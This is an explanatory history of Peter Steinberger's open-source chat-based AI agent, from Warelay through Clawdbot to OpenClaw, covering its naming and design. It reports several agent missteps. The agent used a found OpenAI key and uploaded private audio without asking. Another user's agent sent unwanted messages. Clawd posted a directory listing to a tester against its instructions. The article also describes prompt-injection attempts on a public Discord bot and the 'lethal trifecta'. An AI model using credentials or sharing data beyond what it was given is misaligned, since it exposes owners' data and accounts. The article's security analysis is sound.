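# From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw: How Peter Steinberger's AI Agent Was Built and Renamed

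## The agent, its maker and its five names

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and within ten weeks the software had gone through five names: Warelay, Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw. It became widely known as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic objected on trademark grounds, and on 27 January 2026 Steinberger renamed the software Moltbot. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw by his own choice.

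An AI agent is software that lets a language model run commands and use tools to carry out tasks, as well as answer in text. Steinberger gives an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from February 2026. He walks past a poster for an event and sends a picture of it to his agent on WhatsApp, much as he might send it to a friend. He wants to know whether he has time, whether the event is any good and whether his friends might come. A program on his computer receives the message and passes it to a language model. The model reads the poster and runs whatever commands it needs, such as one to check a calendar, which a chatbot without tools could not do. The program then sends the answer back as an ordinary chat message.

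Steinberger stressed in his OpenClaw blog post announcing the final name that the agent runs where its user chooses, on a laptop, a home server or a rented server, so the user keeps the data. This is true of the agent, but the language model, which the user picks separately, usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Binns (2026) notes in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that each person who installs the software runs a separate copy, or "instance", of it.

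Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which programmers run from a terminal, a window for typed commands. Codex is OpenAI's rival coding agent. Steinberger told Fridman that he had built most of his project with Codex, although the project had a name that punned on Claude. GitHub is a website where programmers keep source code, and it records each saved change, or commit, with a time and an identifier. Users can bookmark a project with a star, and OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars when Steinberger announced that name. npm is the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript and TypeScript packages.

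### Steinberger before November 2025

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria and studied software engineering at the Vienna University of Technology. According to Roytburg's (2026) *Fortune* profile, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, he started PSPDFKit in 2011 while waiting six months for an American work visa. The company sells code that developers build into their apps to display PDF files, and it later added tools to annotate and sign them. The idea came when he wanted to show a PDF on an iPad for a friend and found the existing tools poor. By his account, the code ended up on more than a billion devices. He also told Fridman that he is bad at naming things, citing "PSPDF" and the five names of his current project.

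Sources differ on when he left the company. Roytburg dates the exit, reportedly worth €100 million, to 2023. Steinberger's GitHub profile, under his handle steipete, puts it in 2021. The company took its first outside investment in October 2021, and in his blog post *Finding My Spark Again*, he wrote that the investor Insight acquired the majority and that he sold his shares after more than 13 years. Thirteen years from 2011 would be 2024. Fridman mentions three years away from programming, which would have begun in 2022 if counted back from Steinberger's return in 2025. A gradual departure would fit most of these figures, with a first sale in 2021 and the end of his involvement later, but Steinberger does not set out the sequence in his profile or the post.

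He is much more open about the state he was in. He wrote that he felt "very broken" after the sale, and that he tried parties, therapy, ayahuasca and a move to another country. He told Fridman about sitting in front of a screen, unable to write code.

Roytburg dates Steinberger's return to April 2025, when he tried to build a tool for analysing Twitter and found that AI could now handle the repetitive parts of programming. In a podcast passage quoted by manton (2026), Steinberger described "this realization that I can build everything now". He said he previously had to choose his side projects carefully because software is hard.

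He took to Claude Code in particular. In one post on his website, where he writes as steipete, he introduces himself as a "Claudoholic", and in another he names Claude Code as his main tool. He also founded a meetup called Claude Code Anonymous. He had been a public enthusiast for Anthropic's product for months by the time he punned on Claude's name, so affection is a more likely motive than a plan to trade on the company's name. He has since renamed the meetup Agents Anonymous "for reasons", as he put it to Fridman.

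Steinberger started thinking about a personal assistant that same April, but he assumed the big AI companies would build one and moved on to other things. In November, annoyed that nobody had, he made a prototype that connected WhatsApp to Claude Code.

### Five names and their dates

The best evidence for the dates is the project's README, the introductory page GitHub displays with a project's code. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) extracted every version of the README's first line from the project's history, with the time of each change. The table follows his list and gives the number of days from each date to the next.

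| Name | First in the README | Days until the next name | Description beside the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warelay | 24 November 2025 | 9 | WhatsApp relay |
| Clawdis | 3 December 2025 | 32 | WhatsApp gateway for AI agents |
| Clawdbot | 4 January 2026 | 23 | Personal AI assistant |
| Moltbot | 27 January 2026 | 3 | Personal AI assistant |
| OpenClaw | 30 January 2026 | – | Personal AI assistant |

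Willison's own list has six entries because "CLAWDBOT" was written in capitals until 10 January and his tool counted the change of case as a new name. Steinberger settled on a description before the software drew public attention. "Personal AI Assistant" replaced the wording about gateways on 19 December, while the software was still called Clawdis, and stayed through all three later names.

Two of the dates are in dispute. In February 2026, Willison (2026) dated the first commit to 25 November, but the README history he published in May starts on 24 November, which is correct. Time zones do not explain the difference, because the earliest README line dates from 11:23 a.m. in Central Europe, when it was already 24 November in California. A more likely explanation is that 25 November is the oldest date in the project's list of releases. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2025), as it stood in mid-December,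 begins with two versions from that day, but there were earlier versions. NewReleases' *warelay 0.1.1*, a copy of the notes for a version missing from that changelog, includes the item "Lowercased branding", and the README's first line changed from "Warelay" to "warelay" at 17:47 on 24 November.

The evidence suggests that the software became Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, although some accounts give 2 January. Willison's list shows no change on 2 January. The commit that renamed the project, Clawdbot's *chore*, has the same identifier as the README change of 4 January. It replaced "clawdis" with "clawdbot" in commands, folder names and documentation. Until then, developers had to type `clawdis` to run the program. The 4 January release notes in Clawdbot's *Changelog* (2026) include the phrase "Rename completion", so the renaming may have started slightly earlier. Steinberger may also have bought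 the web address or mentioned the name in public on 2 January.

A larger error is common in the press, which often says Clawdbot was released in November or December 2025. Part of this is shorthand, since journalists applied the name their readers knew to the project's whole history. The rest comes from programmers replacing the old name throughout the files when they rename software, including in the historical notes. In mid-December, a changelog entry began "First Clawdis release post rebrand". The commit of 4 January changed "Clawdis" to "Clawdbot", and the shortened changelog that followed lists a "First Clawdbot release" under 19 December, two weeks before the name was in use. A reporter who checked the project's records in late January could have copied that date in good faith.

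The same thing had already happened once, in the mid-December changelog, where the notes for 28 November contain the command `clawdis heartbeat`, although the name Clawdis did not exist until 3 December. GitHub adds to the confusion because a project's old releases move with it to its new address. NewReleases lists version 0.1.1 under the heading "clawdbot", directly above an instruction to install "warelay".

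Nobody seriously disputes the last two dates. The *refactor* commit that introduced the final name, OpenClaw, matches the README change at 03:15 Central European Time on 30 January, which was the evening of 29 January in New York.

### The software, the assistant and the mascot

Reports regularly mix up Clawdbot and two characters named Clawd. Clawdbot was software that anyone could install. One Clawd was Steinberger's own assistant, a lobster character that ran on Clawdbot. The other is the mascot of Anthropic's Claude Code and is not part of Steinberger's project.

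The project's early documents distinguish the assistant from the software. On the day the project became Clawdis, Steinberger (2025) published a jokey origin story in *The Lore of CLAWDIS*. In it, Clawd is a "Space Lobster" and Clawdis is the home built for it. The character's creed is "I am Clawd. I live in the CLAWDIS." In technical terms, Clawd was the Claude model together with text files on Steinberger's computer that described its personality and stored its instructions and memories. Clawdis was the program that connected the model and files to WhatsApp. Anyone else who installed Clawdis got this connection and gave their own agent its character.

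The software has had five names, but its lobster character has had only two. According to the project's OpenClaw lore page, the lobster was called Clawd from 25 November 2025 to 27 January 2026 and then became Molty. It kept that name when the software became OpenClaw three days later.

People used the names interchangeably from the start. Krause, in *openclaw my automation setup*, reproduces WhatsApp chats from a group with Steinberger in which "Clawdis" and "Clawd" both appear as names for his bot. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer introduced its interview with Steinberger by describing OpenClaw as "formerly: Clawd". Steinberger also mixed the names in his announcement of 30 January, which gives the sequence as "from Clawd to Moltbot to OpenClaw". That sequence starts with the character, continues with the software and leaves out Clawdis and Clawdbot. In the same post he wrote that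 Anthropic's legal team had asked him to reconsider "Clawd". A reader who knows only the Claude Code mascot by that name could easily think he meant the mascot.

### What the history rests on

Most of the information about the renamings comes from Steinberger's posts and interviews, and from the project's own pages, which he and other contributors wrote. Press reports add some outside detail, but they largely repeat what he said about his motives and feelings. Much of Roytburg's profile, for example, draws on the Fridman interview. A news article that agrees with Steinberger's account is therefore only weak confirmation of it. The commit times are better evidence because software recorded them as the changes happened.

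The wording of the project's pages is less reliable than their dates, because later edits replaced some of the names. The lore page describes Steinberger settling on a new name at 6:14 on the morning of 27 January. In the version from the Moltbot documentation, he ends with "let's go with moltbot". In the current version, the same 6:14 line ends with "let's go with openclaw", a name he chose three days later. The current version also gives the stolen Twitter handle as @openclaw, while the earlier text has @clawdbot. Where the versions differ, the older one is more reliable.

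The transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast is the fullest account Steinberger has given, but it has a different weakness. A human transcriber typed it, and it carries an explicit warning about errors. "Clawdis" appears as "Claude's", "Moltbot" as "Mod Bot", and the web address with Clawdbot's name as "ClaudeBot". Some of these errors change the spelling that was in dispute. A literal reader would think Steinberger had registered a web address containing Anthropic's trademark, "Claude", when he had used the soundalike "Clawd". Fridman's spoken introduction also skips a step by saying that Anthropic asked for a change "to OpenClaw". Anthropic asked Steinberger to drop the old name, and he first replaced it with Moltbot.

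## How a WhatsApp relay became an agent

### Two experiments before November

In the spring of 2025, Steinberger imagined an assistant more personal than the relay he built that November. In his interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, which Versolexis reproduces as an automatic transcript, he said it would ask how a meeting with a friend had gone. It might also mention that he hadn't texted Thomas in three weeks and that Thomas was in town. It would need to know a great deal about him, and his WhatsApp messages were an obvious place to start.

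He loaded the messages into GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and asked it questions such as "What makes this friendship meaningful?" He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sent results to his friends and they got teary-eyed. In this experiment, the model could interpret old messages but couldn't carry out tasks for him.

VibeTunnel, by contrast, gave Steinberger full access to his terminal, but he still had to type the commands and keep track of sessions and folders himself. It displays a computer's terminal in a web browser, so that someone at lunch can check on a coding agent and give it the next task. In a post on steipete.me, Steinberger recounts building it at a hackathon in about 24 hours with the programmers Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, and says Claude Code did much of the work. In another post on the site,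 *VibeTunnel's first AI-anniversary*, he counted 2,842 commits from 32 contributors a month after the first release.

He stopped after about two months because it worked too well. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, he told the start-up investor Y Combinator that he kept catching himself coding while he was with friends.

Meanwhile, he had left building the assistant to the big AI companies. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had also held off because the models that summer "weren't quite there yet". This probably mattered more than he acknowledges elsewhere, because the prototype he built in November contained very little technology of his own and got most of its abilities from the model and Claude Code.

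### The one-hour prototype

A small annoyance got him started again. He had gone to the kitchen and wanted to know whether the coding agent on his computer had finished. This was the problem VibeTunnel was meant to solve, and it had little to do with Thomas or friendship. He connected WhatsApp to Claude Code in an hour, and described the result to Y Combinator as "a little bit of glue" between the two.

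An early warelay README includes the settings he was using, which show how the loop worked. When a WhatsApp message arrived, the relay first compared the sender's phone number with a list of permitted numbers. (The list was optional, and without one the relay answered anybody.) It then put a short instruction in front of the message, telling the model that it was an assistant on the user's Mac and should keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Finally it started Claude Code with a command that looked roughly like this:

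`claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions "instruction and message"`

The `-p` option makes Claude Code print its answer and exit instead of opening an interactive session. The longer option lets it run commands without asking for approval. Steinberger needed something like this because he couldn't approve commands on his Mac while he was out with his phone, but it also meant that nobody checked commands before they ran.

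Claude Code then had up to ten minutes to read files and run commands on the Mac to find an answer. The relay sent the text Claude Code printed back to WhatsApp. It also kept a session number for each sender and passed it to Claude Code with the next message, so the conversation could continue. After an hour of silence, or when the user typed `/new`, the relay started a new session.

This README describes a version Steinberger had already prepared for other people, with support for Twilio, a paid service for sending messages from a business number. The one-hour version was presumably cruder. There is no independent record that it took an hour, but the basic loop is short enough to make that believable.

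It was slow because every message started Claude Code from scratch. The program had to load before the model could receive the question, and it shut down after each answer.

Steinberger spent a few more hours adding image support because a screenshot, even a badly cropped one, gives a model a lot of context for very little effort. He hasn't explained what took the time, but it was probably the file handling. Text can go straight into a command, while the relay has to save a picture from WhatsApp as a file on the computer and give Claude Code its location. To send a picture back, the relay has to upload it. A later warelay README describes some of this work, such as shrinking images to at most 2,048 pixels and recompressing those above WhatsApp's size limit. Once this worked, the relay could pass Claude Code files as well as text, which later proved useful for more than images.

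### The voice message in Marrakesh

Soon afterwards Steinberger went to Marrakesh for a friend's birthday. The internet connection was unreliable, but WhatsApp messages got through, and he used the relay constantly to find restaurants and translate things he had photographed. Once, while walking through the city, he sent a question as a voice message without thinking about it. A typing indicator appeared, and about ten seconds later he had an answer, although he had never built support for voice.

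The typing indicator was less mysterious than it seemed to him, since the early README has the relay switch it on whenever it begins a reply, whatever the message contains. The answer was the real surprise. He asked the agent how it had done it, and he has retold its explanation in several interviews. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. The file had no extension, the ending such as ".mp3" that normally identifies a file's type. The agent inspected the header, the first few bytes of the file, and found that it was audio in the Opus format.
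2. It converted the audio to another format with ffmpeg, a free program for processing sound and video.
3. It looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, which can run on a user's own machine. Steinberger hadn't installed it.
4. It found an OpenAI key on the computer. A key of this kind works like a password that lets a program use OpenAI's services at the owner's expense.
5. It sent the audio to OpenAI with curl, a standard command for transferring data over the internet, and got a transcript back.
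6. It answered the question in the transcript.

Steinberger was especially impressed that the agent didn't install Whisper, which would have meant downloading a model and waiting for minutes. He takes this as a sign of cleverness, and it may be, but he is relying on the agent's later explanation. Language models can give plausible reasons for actions they took for other reasons or for none.

The rest of the story is credible. The audio is Opus in one telling and OGG in another, but both can be true because OGG is the usual wrapper for Opus audio. Each step is an ordinary command that coding agents routinely run. It is less clear whether he had really built nothing for voice. Clawdbot's changelog from December lists "optional audio transcription" under 26 November, and the example in the later README sends recordings to the same OpenAI service. He gives no date for the trip. If it came before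 the feature was added, he probably turned the agent's improvisation into a feature. Otherwise, the feature already existed and he hadn't switched it on.

In either case, Steinberger didn't need to foresee voice messages, because he had given the model a general tool, the command line, and through it access to every program on his computer. A developer who instead gives an assistant one function for the weather and another for the calendar has to foresee each thing a user might want. Steinberger told Y Combinator that models trained to be good at coding have to be good at creative problem-solving, and that the skill carries over to other tasks.

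Some luck and a lot of preparation also helped. The agent needed ffmpeg, a working key and an internet connection, and would have had more difficulty on a bare machine. Steinberger had also spent months writing small command-line programs that control his lights, music and even his bed, and the relay could use all of them from its first day.

The same six steps look worse from a security point of view. An agent searched a computer for credentials, used a key nobody had given it for that purpose, and uploaded a private recording to an outside company, all without asking. Steinberger was delighted, because it was his key and he wanted the answer. But an agent could do the same things for a bad reason. Fortune (2026) reported on a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage. The same article lists three properties that make such software dangerous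 in combination, which one researcher called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside world, and exposure to untrusted content. The agent in Marrakesh clearly had the first two, but it had little exposure to untrusted content as long as Steinberger was the only person writing to it.

### From relay to gateway

The relay was arguably part of an agent from the first hour, since Claude Code was already an agent. But Anthropic had made that agent, and Steinberger's code only carried messages to and from it. Over the next six weeks, he built most of the rest himself.

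By 27 November the software could act without waiting for a message. It prompted the model at regular intervals, every ten minutes by default, a feature Steinberger called the heartbeat. If the model had nothing to report, it returned a fixed phrase and the relay sent nothing to the user. Steinberger told The Pragmatic Engineer that he used the agent as an alarm clock in Morocco. It was running on his desktop computer in London, and when he didn't answer its messages, it connected to the laptop he had with him and turned on music. According to Roytburg, the agent also checked on Steinberger after he had surgery, without being asked.

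The 2 December release let users replace Claude Code with another coding agent, such as Codex or Zechner's Pi. A day later the software, now called Clawdis, began keeping a Pi process running between messages, which avoided the slow start each time. On 5 December Steinberger removed support for every agent except Pi. The program therefore stopped running Claude Code a month before it became Clawdbot, although users could still choose Claude as the language model.

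The release of 19 December introduced the gateway. The United Nations University (UNU) describes it as a single long-running process that sits between the user's chat apps, the tools and the language model. It keeps the chat apps connected and, by default, treats all of a user's private chats as one conversation, while each group chat stays separate. So a user could start something on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram. For safety, the gateway accepted connections only from programs on the same computer, though a separate bridge could link phones to it.

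Clawdbot's README from January lists more than ten chat services, including Slack, Signal, iMessage and Microsoft Teams. Steinberger estimated that switching from one service to many would have taken him two weeks by hand, and that Codex did it in about three hours. He said of the result, "Mostly I move around text in different shapes", and added that nothing in it was really difficult.

Software of this type replies to every message, which is fine in a one-to-one chat but unbearable in a group. From 3 December, Clawdis normally answered in a WhatsApp group only when someone mentioned it, and it gave the model a list of the members and the recent messages. Steinberger also added a special "no reply" answer that the model can return when it has nothing to add, in which case the software sends no message. The 27 December release fixed a related problem in which the typing indicator came on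 even when no message was going to follow.

### Memory and source code

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent had to write down anything it needed to remember. Steinberger stored these notes as Markdown files, which are plain text with simple marks for headings and lists, and added a database that finds passages by meaning. He told Fridman this was an early stage, "level two or three", and that the ultimate version would be a model that keeps learning from experience.

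Users can open and correct plain files, and keep them when they switch models. But the files soon contain very private information, because people talk to their agents about personal problems. Steinberger told OpenClaw Tutorials' interviewer that his own files contained things he wouldn't want leaked.

Steinberger also gave the agent information about itself: where its source code and documentation were, which model it was using and which settings were on. Warelay was on npm in its first weeks, although he recalls that for a long time people could install the software only by building it from source. Many early users did have the source code on their computers, so they could ask the agent to change something they disliked. The agent would edit the code, and from 27 December it also had a tool for restarting the gateway to apply changes.

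Steinberger calls this self-modifying software and says he hardly planned it. It grew out of how he fixed bugs. He would ask the agent which tools it could see and what error it was getting, then tell it to read its own source code and find the cause. The term is fair for the program, but the language model, which does the reasoning, stayed the same.

This led to a flood of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owner can accept or reject. Many came from people who had never written software, and Steinberger said their inexperience showed. He started calling them "prompt requests" and cared more about what the sender had asked an AI to do than about the resulting code. He usually had his own agent rewrite the change. Still, he considered every first pull request "a win for our society".

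### The bot on Discord

The pull request that had the most effect came from a contributor known as Shadow, who added support for Discord, a chat service where communities run their own servers. Steinberger first thought it had no place in a WhatsApp relay, but he accepted it because he wanted to show the agent to strangers without giving them his phone number. Fridman suggested that the project was still called Warelay at the time, and Steinberger agreed. However, Clawdis (2025) announced the release that introduced Discord support on 27 December, more than three weeks after the first change of name. The pull request may have waited that long to be released, or both men may have misremembered.

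Around New Year, Steinberger put his own agent on a public Discord server. It could read and change anything on his computer, and he hadn't yet built a sandbox to limit what it could reach. He relied on an instruction in the prompt that told the agent to respond to everyone but take orders only from him. Visitors watched him use it to build the software, check his cameras and play music. All he had wanted in November was to check from the kitchen whether his coding agents had finished, and he could now ask the agent to look at his screen and tell him.

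Some of the visitors tried to take over the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes a message that the model mistakes for an instruction from its owner. Steinberger said the agent laughed at them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a few days of failed attempts by curious visitors don't show that a skilled attacker would have failed too. An instruction in a prompt is only more text for the model to take into account and can't block a command the way a sandbox can. The agent was also now receiving untrusted content, the third part of the lethal trifecta, all day. A month later, in his announcement on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger described prompt injection as an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

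Summify's summary of another Steinberger interview describes one of those nights. After hours of work, he shut the program down and went to bed, but it restarted itself. In the morning he found hundreds of messages and panicked, but the agent had done no harm. The operating system had probably restarted it, since by then Clawdis could run as a background service on the Mac, and macOS can be set to relaunch such a service when it stops.

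Steinberger made the defaults stricter within about a week of the experiment, well before most of the software's later users had heard of it. The release notes for 8 January, as edited in the commit Clawdbot's *docs* (2026), list private messages as "locked down by default" on all chat services, with a pairing step for new contacts. The same release added default sandbox settings.

### The pace, and the first fans

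Steinberger made more than 6,600 commits in January alone, according to the show notes in Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*. The notes date from the day after the project was renamed Moltbot, so he averaged nearly 240 a day, and he claimed 600 on his busiest day. Some of these commits may have gone to his dozens of other projects, but most probably went into Clawdbot. In mid-February, Willison's *4 posts tagged “peter-steinberger”* put the project's total at 10,000 commits from 600 contributors.

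He managed this by running between four and ten coding agents at the same time, depending on how well he had slept. Codex could spend ten minutes reading files before it changed anything, so he used the wait to direct the others. He no longer read most of the code and instead required the agents to run automatic checks and tests on his computer before a change went in. The number of commits is therefore a good measure of how fast the software was changing, but not of how good it was.

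Hardly anyone had noticed the project before January. Pkg Stats' *warelay* shows 1,125 downloads for the package, a modest number because automated systems download packages too. Friends who saw the agent in use wanted it, but the response was muted when Steinberger described it on Twitter. He concluded that people had to experience it.

The Discord server let them do that. Steinberger says that on 1 January the project also got its first real fan among influencers, who made videos about it. The podcast transcript gives the name as "dachitze", which isn't enough to identify the person. Within a week Clawdbot went from about 100 GitHub stars to 3,300. The public bot and the videos came so close together that it's difficult to tell which contributed more to the growth. Steinberger credits the bot with making people understand the idea and the videos with the rapid growth that followed. He told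 Fridman that he "felt the storm coming" and slept less and less while he tried to get the software into decent shape.

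## How the lobster gave the agent the names Clawdis and Clawdbot

The name "warelay" described the program, a relay for WhatsApp, which is often abbreviated to "WA". In the README of 25 November 2025, Steinberger introduced the program as a "small CLI" (a program run by typing commands) for sending, receiving and automatically answering messages. He gave it a satellite dish as its symbol.

When Steinberger dropped the name Warelay on 3 December, the README still described a gateway for WhatsApp alone. OpenClaw Academy's *The Complete History of OpenClaw*, an unofficial account, suggests that "WhatsApp" felt too narrow once support for Telegram, Discord and Slack began to arrive, but the dates don't support this as the reason for the change. Telegram first appears in Willison's list of README headings on 8 December, and the oldest lines of OpenClaw's *Discord (Bot API)* (2025), the instructions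 for connecting Discord, date from 15 December. Their timestamp is six hours behind Greenwich, so a contributor in North America probably wrote them, not Steinberger. If so, he and Fridman were wrong to remember the Discord pull request as arriving while the program was still called Warelay.

What had changed by 3 December was the assistant, which now had a name and a character of its own.

### An assistant with a name

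Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his agent had no personality at first. It was Claude Code, which he found friendly in a sycophantic way, and friends on WhatsApp don't write like that. So he told the agent how he wanted it to talk to him, then had it write its own instruction file, AGENTS.md, and give itself a name.

He didn't tell Fridman what the agent answered. The name in the project's files is Clawd, roughly what one would expect a Claude model to name itself. He may also have suggested it, or the two of them may have arrived at it over several messages.

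OpenClaw's current lore page gives Clawd's first day as 25 November. That date is plausible, although the name doesn't appear in the setup guide from that day, which survives in Clawdbot's change history. The guide's sample instruction, which begins "You are a concise WhatsApp assistant", was an example for other people to copy. warelay also added its own identity text, which the guide mentions but doesn't quote, and the name Clawd could have been there.

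The first clear evidence is from 18:17 on 27 November, when Steinberger replaced the sample settings with his own. His instruction began "You are Clawd, an AI assistant running on the user's Mac". Most of the rest was practical, such as where to save files and how long a WhatsApp message could be. Commit messages by Steinberger (2025) show that he added a new introduction "with personality and powers" at 18:32. At 19:07 he renamed the guide from "claude-config" to "clawd" and credited Clawd as its co-author, with the pronouns they/them.

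The text from 18:32 survives in OpenClaw's *Building Your Own AI Personal Assistant with warelay* (2025). It includes instructions for the model to be "Direct and useful, not sycophantic" and to surprise Steinberger occasionally. It also includes the line "You have personality - you're Clawd, not 'an AI assistant'", although Steinberger had called it "an AI assistant" fifteen minutes earlier. Documentation usually lags behind use, so he may have been trying out this wording for days. The software was still called warelay at the time, and he renamed it six days later.

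### What the personality files do

By 3 December, several files held Clawd's instructions and memories, which Steinberger listed on his lore page as "Sacred Texts". Clawd's identity document was soul.md, later written SOUL.md. AGENTS.md held the operating instructions, peter.md described Steinberger, and a folder of notes served as long-term memory.

The November introduction had mixed lines about being direct and having a personality, which belong in a soul file, with operating instructions such as the list of tools and the rule for heartbeats. Separating them lets a user change how the agent talks without touching the rules for how it works.

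A language model produces a reply by continuing the text it receives. These files become part of that text, so they affect the reply without changing the model itself. Steinberger described the models to Fridman as "text completion engines in a way". If the text begins by describing a blunt, opinionated assistant called Clawd, the model is more likely to continue it with a blunt, opinionated reply than with a polite help-desk one.

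In the November version, warelay put the introduction before the first message of each session and started Claude Code in a folder called `clawd`. The introduction included an instruction to read peter.md and a memory file first. Warelay added only the word "ultrathink", which makes Claude Code reason for longer, to later messages, but the introduction was still part of the conversation that Claude Code resumed. Because every new session began with the introduction, Clawd kept the same character across sessions without the model retaining anything between them.

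Fridman suggested that Anthropic's work on "constitutional AI" had inspired the soul file. Steinberger seemed to agree, and added that the agent had also picked up a little from him. In constitutional AI, Anthropic uses a written set of principles to train Claude. The soul file is also a text about how the model should behave, but it doesn't change the model as training does. Clawd's character would disappear if Steinberger deleted the files.

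It is hard to say how well the instructions worked. In Krause's chats from mid-December, the bot doesn't write like a coding tool. It exclaims "LOBSTER BRO!" and imagines other people's bots asking it when Steinberger last slept. It also thanks Steinberger at length for everything, including his trust, even though its instructions told it not to be sycophantic. The November introduction had ended by telling the model that Steinberger trusted it with a lot of power. If a similar line was still in the files, the bot probably got the idea of his trust from that line and its effusive tone from Claude.

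The files were even less reliable as a way of enforcing rules. On 3 December Mario Zechner, who was testing Clawd's security, asked it in a group chat to run `find ~`, which lists every file and folder in a user's home directory, and post the output. Clawd did so. Steinberger recorded his reply as "clawd what did we discuss about talking with people xD", so the agent already had some instruction about this and hadn't followed it. The same day, Zechner told the group that he and Clawd were having an affair in private messages. Clawd checked the message logs and didn't accept the claim.

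Other people could soon give their agents characters too. Clawdbot's changelog for 21 December lists a "workspace bootstrap ritual", apparently an early form of the setup conversation Steinberger described to Fridman, in which users give their agent a character. On the current lore page, the file about the owner has the generic name USER.md, which fits any owner.

### The lobster and its time machine

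The first lobster in the project's records is an emoji for marking the assistant's replies. Some people have only one phone number, so they write to their assistant in the WhatsApp chat with themselves, where their messages and the assistant's replies appear under the same name. Early on 29 November, Steinberger added a setting that puts a marker in front of the replies, and gave the lobster emoji as an example. His own settings included the lobster, and the next day he had to fix automated tests that were failing after they picked up those settings. Clawdbot's changelog of 2 December recommends "something cute" as a marker and again shows a lobster.

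The setup guide introduced Clawd with a waving hand two days before the lobster emoji appeared, so the name came before the lobster in the published files. The gap is short, and Steinberger may have been joking about lobsters in private before either date, but this is the order one would expect if the lobster came from the "claw" in the name.

At lunchtime on 3 December, the warelay README still described warelay as the software and Clawd as the assistant Steinberger ran on it. Three hours later he renamed the software Clawdis and replaced the satellite dish with a lobster. OpenClaw's *CLAWDIS* (2025), the new README, says the software "was built for Clawd" and credits Clawd as "The space lobster who demanded a better name". The credit is a joke, but it matches the order of events Steinberger gave Fridman. People still had to install the program from npm as `warelay`.

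Both the README and the lore page give the formula "CLAWDIS = CLAW + TARDIS". The TARDIS is the time machine in the British television series *Doctor Who*. Clawdis keeps only the last three letters of TARDIS, and the D also completes "Clawd", so the name contains both "claw" and "Clawd". OpenClaw Academy explains the ending as a classical suffix, but the README from that time shows that this is wrong.

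For Steinberger, the pun also described how the software was built. He told Fridman that the TARDIS "is basically the, the harness". A harness is the program around a language model that passes it messages, runs the commands it generates and returns the results. In the joke, the model is the lobster and the harness is the machine it lives in. "Bigger on the inside (130k tokens!)" extends the comparison to the amount of text the model could take in at once, which was far more than a user saw in the small chat window. Steinberger said he couldn't call the software TARDIS, presumably because the word belongs to the BBC, but he doesn't seem to have worried about using a name that sounded like Claude.

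The catchphrase came from the same series. The Daleks, the Doctor's best-known enemies, shout "EXTERMINATE!", and on 3 December Steinberger put "EXFOLIATE! EXFOLIATE!" at the top of the README. According to the lore page, the Daleks destroy civilisations and the lobsters promote good skincare. Clawd also sometimes sent the word as a voice message. To exfoliate is to remove an outer layer of skin, which is close to what a lobster does when it molts. But the December page doesn't mention molting, so any link to the later name Moltbot is probably a coincidence.

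The lobster's creed on the page is partly a list of recent mistakes and fixes. Its promise not to "dump directories to strangers" refers to the incident with Zechner that day. Another promise is to "always remember to use heredoc for exclamation marks". A heredoc passes a block of text to a command without the terminal changing special characters in it. The day before, Steinberger had documented a workaround for the way Claude Code handled exclamation marks. Clawd also promises not to tweet without permission. Six days earlier, Steinberger had documented how it replied to tweets on its own.

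### Why a lobster?

Steinberger's explanations differ in emphasis. In the OpenClaw blog post of 30 January, he called Clawd "a playful pun on 'Claude' with a claw". Two weeks later, he told Fridman that there had been "no big grand plan", that he was a big *Doctor Who* fan and that he wanted to make the thing weird. He began to explain how the lobster came about, but broke off to talk about the TARDIS.

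These accounts can both be true. The pun explains how Steinberger got from Claude to a claw, but not why he chose a lobster over a crab. His wish for something weird explains why he kept the lobster and put it in a time machine. He may have chosen the lobster only because its emoji happened to suit the name, though that is a guess.

According to a Business Insider article excerpted in Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*, the agent instead took its name from "the monster users see while reloading Claude Code", which is the Claude Code mascot. Steinberger had used Claude Code heavily for months, so he could easily have seen the mascot and known its name. This origin would also explain why the agent and the mascot have the same name.

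There are reasons to doubt this claim. The excerpt doesn't attribute it to Steinberger, and the project's pages from November and December don't mention the mascot. They trace Clawd to the Claude model, with phrases such as "Born from Claude's weights". The name could also have arisen twice independently, because it is an obvious pun on Claude and claws. A reporter describes the character as a monster, which doesn't explain the lobster. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* notes that Anthropic owns the Clawd trademark, but that doesn't establish where Steinberger got the word.

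The pun on Claude is the best-supported explanation for the name. Steinberger, or the agent if it chose the name, may have thought of the word "claw" because of the mascot, but only the messages in which they settled on the name could show this.

### A short domain

The agent was called Clawdis for 32 days. Steinberger said the name "never really rolled off the tongue", and that this became more of a problem "when more people came". The dates fit his account, since he had put the agent on the public Discord server around New Year and changed the name on 4 January.

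Steinberger talked the new name over with the agent, as he had with the first one. Then he got the domain clawd.bot, which spells Clawdbot without the dot. He told Fridman that he loved it because it was short and catchy, and he thought, "Yeah, let's do that." He seems to have chosen the name because of the domain. He added that he hadn't expected the project to get so big.

Clawdbot's changelog gives no reason for the name change. It records only the new name and a switch to date-based version numbers to mark the transition. Steinberger didn't write a new origin story either. On Clawdbot's lore page from January, someone had replaced the earlier names throughout the old text. The page now opens by describing Clawdbot, instead of Warelay, as the "sensible name" that came before the lobster, then announces Clawdbot's birth a few lines later. The formula now reads "CLAWDBOT = CLAW + TARDIS",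 which no longer works because the new name contains nothing from "TARDIS".

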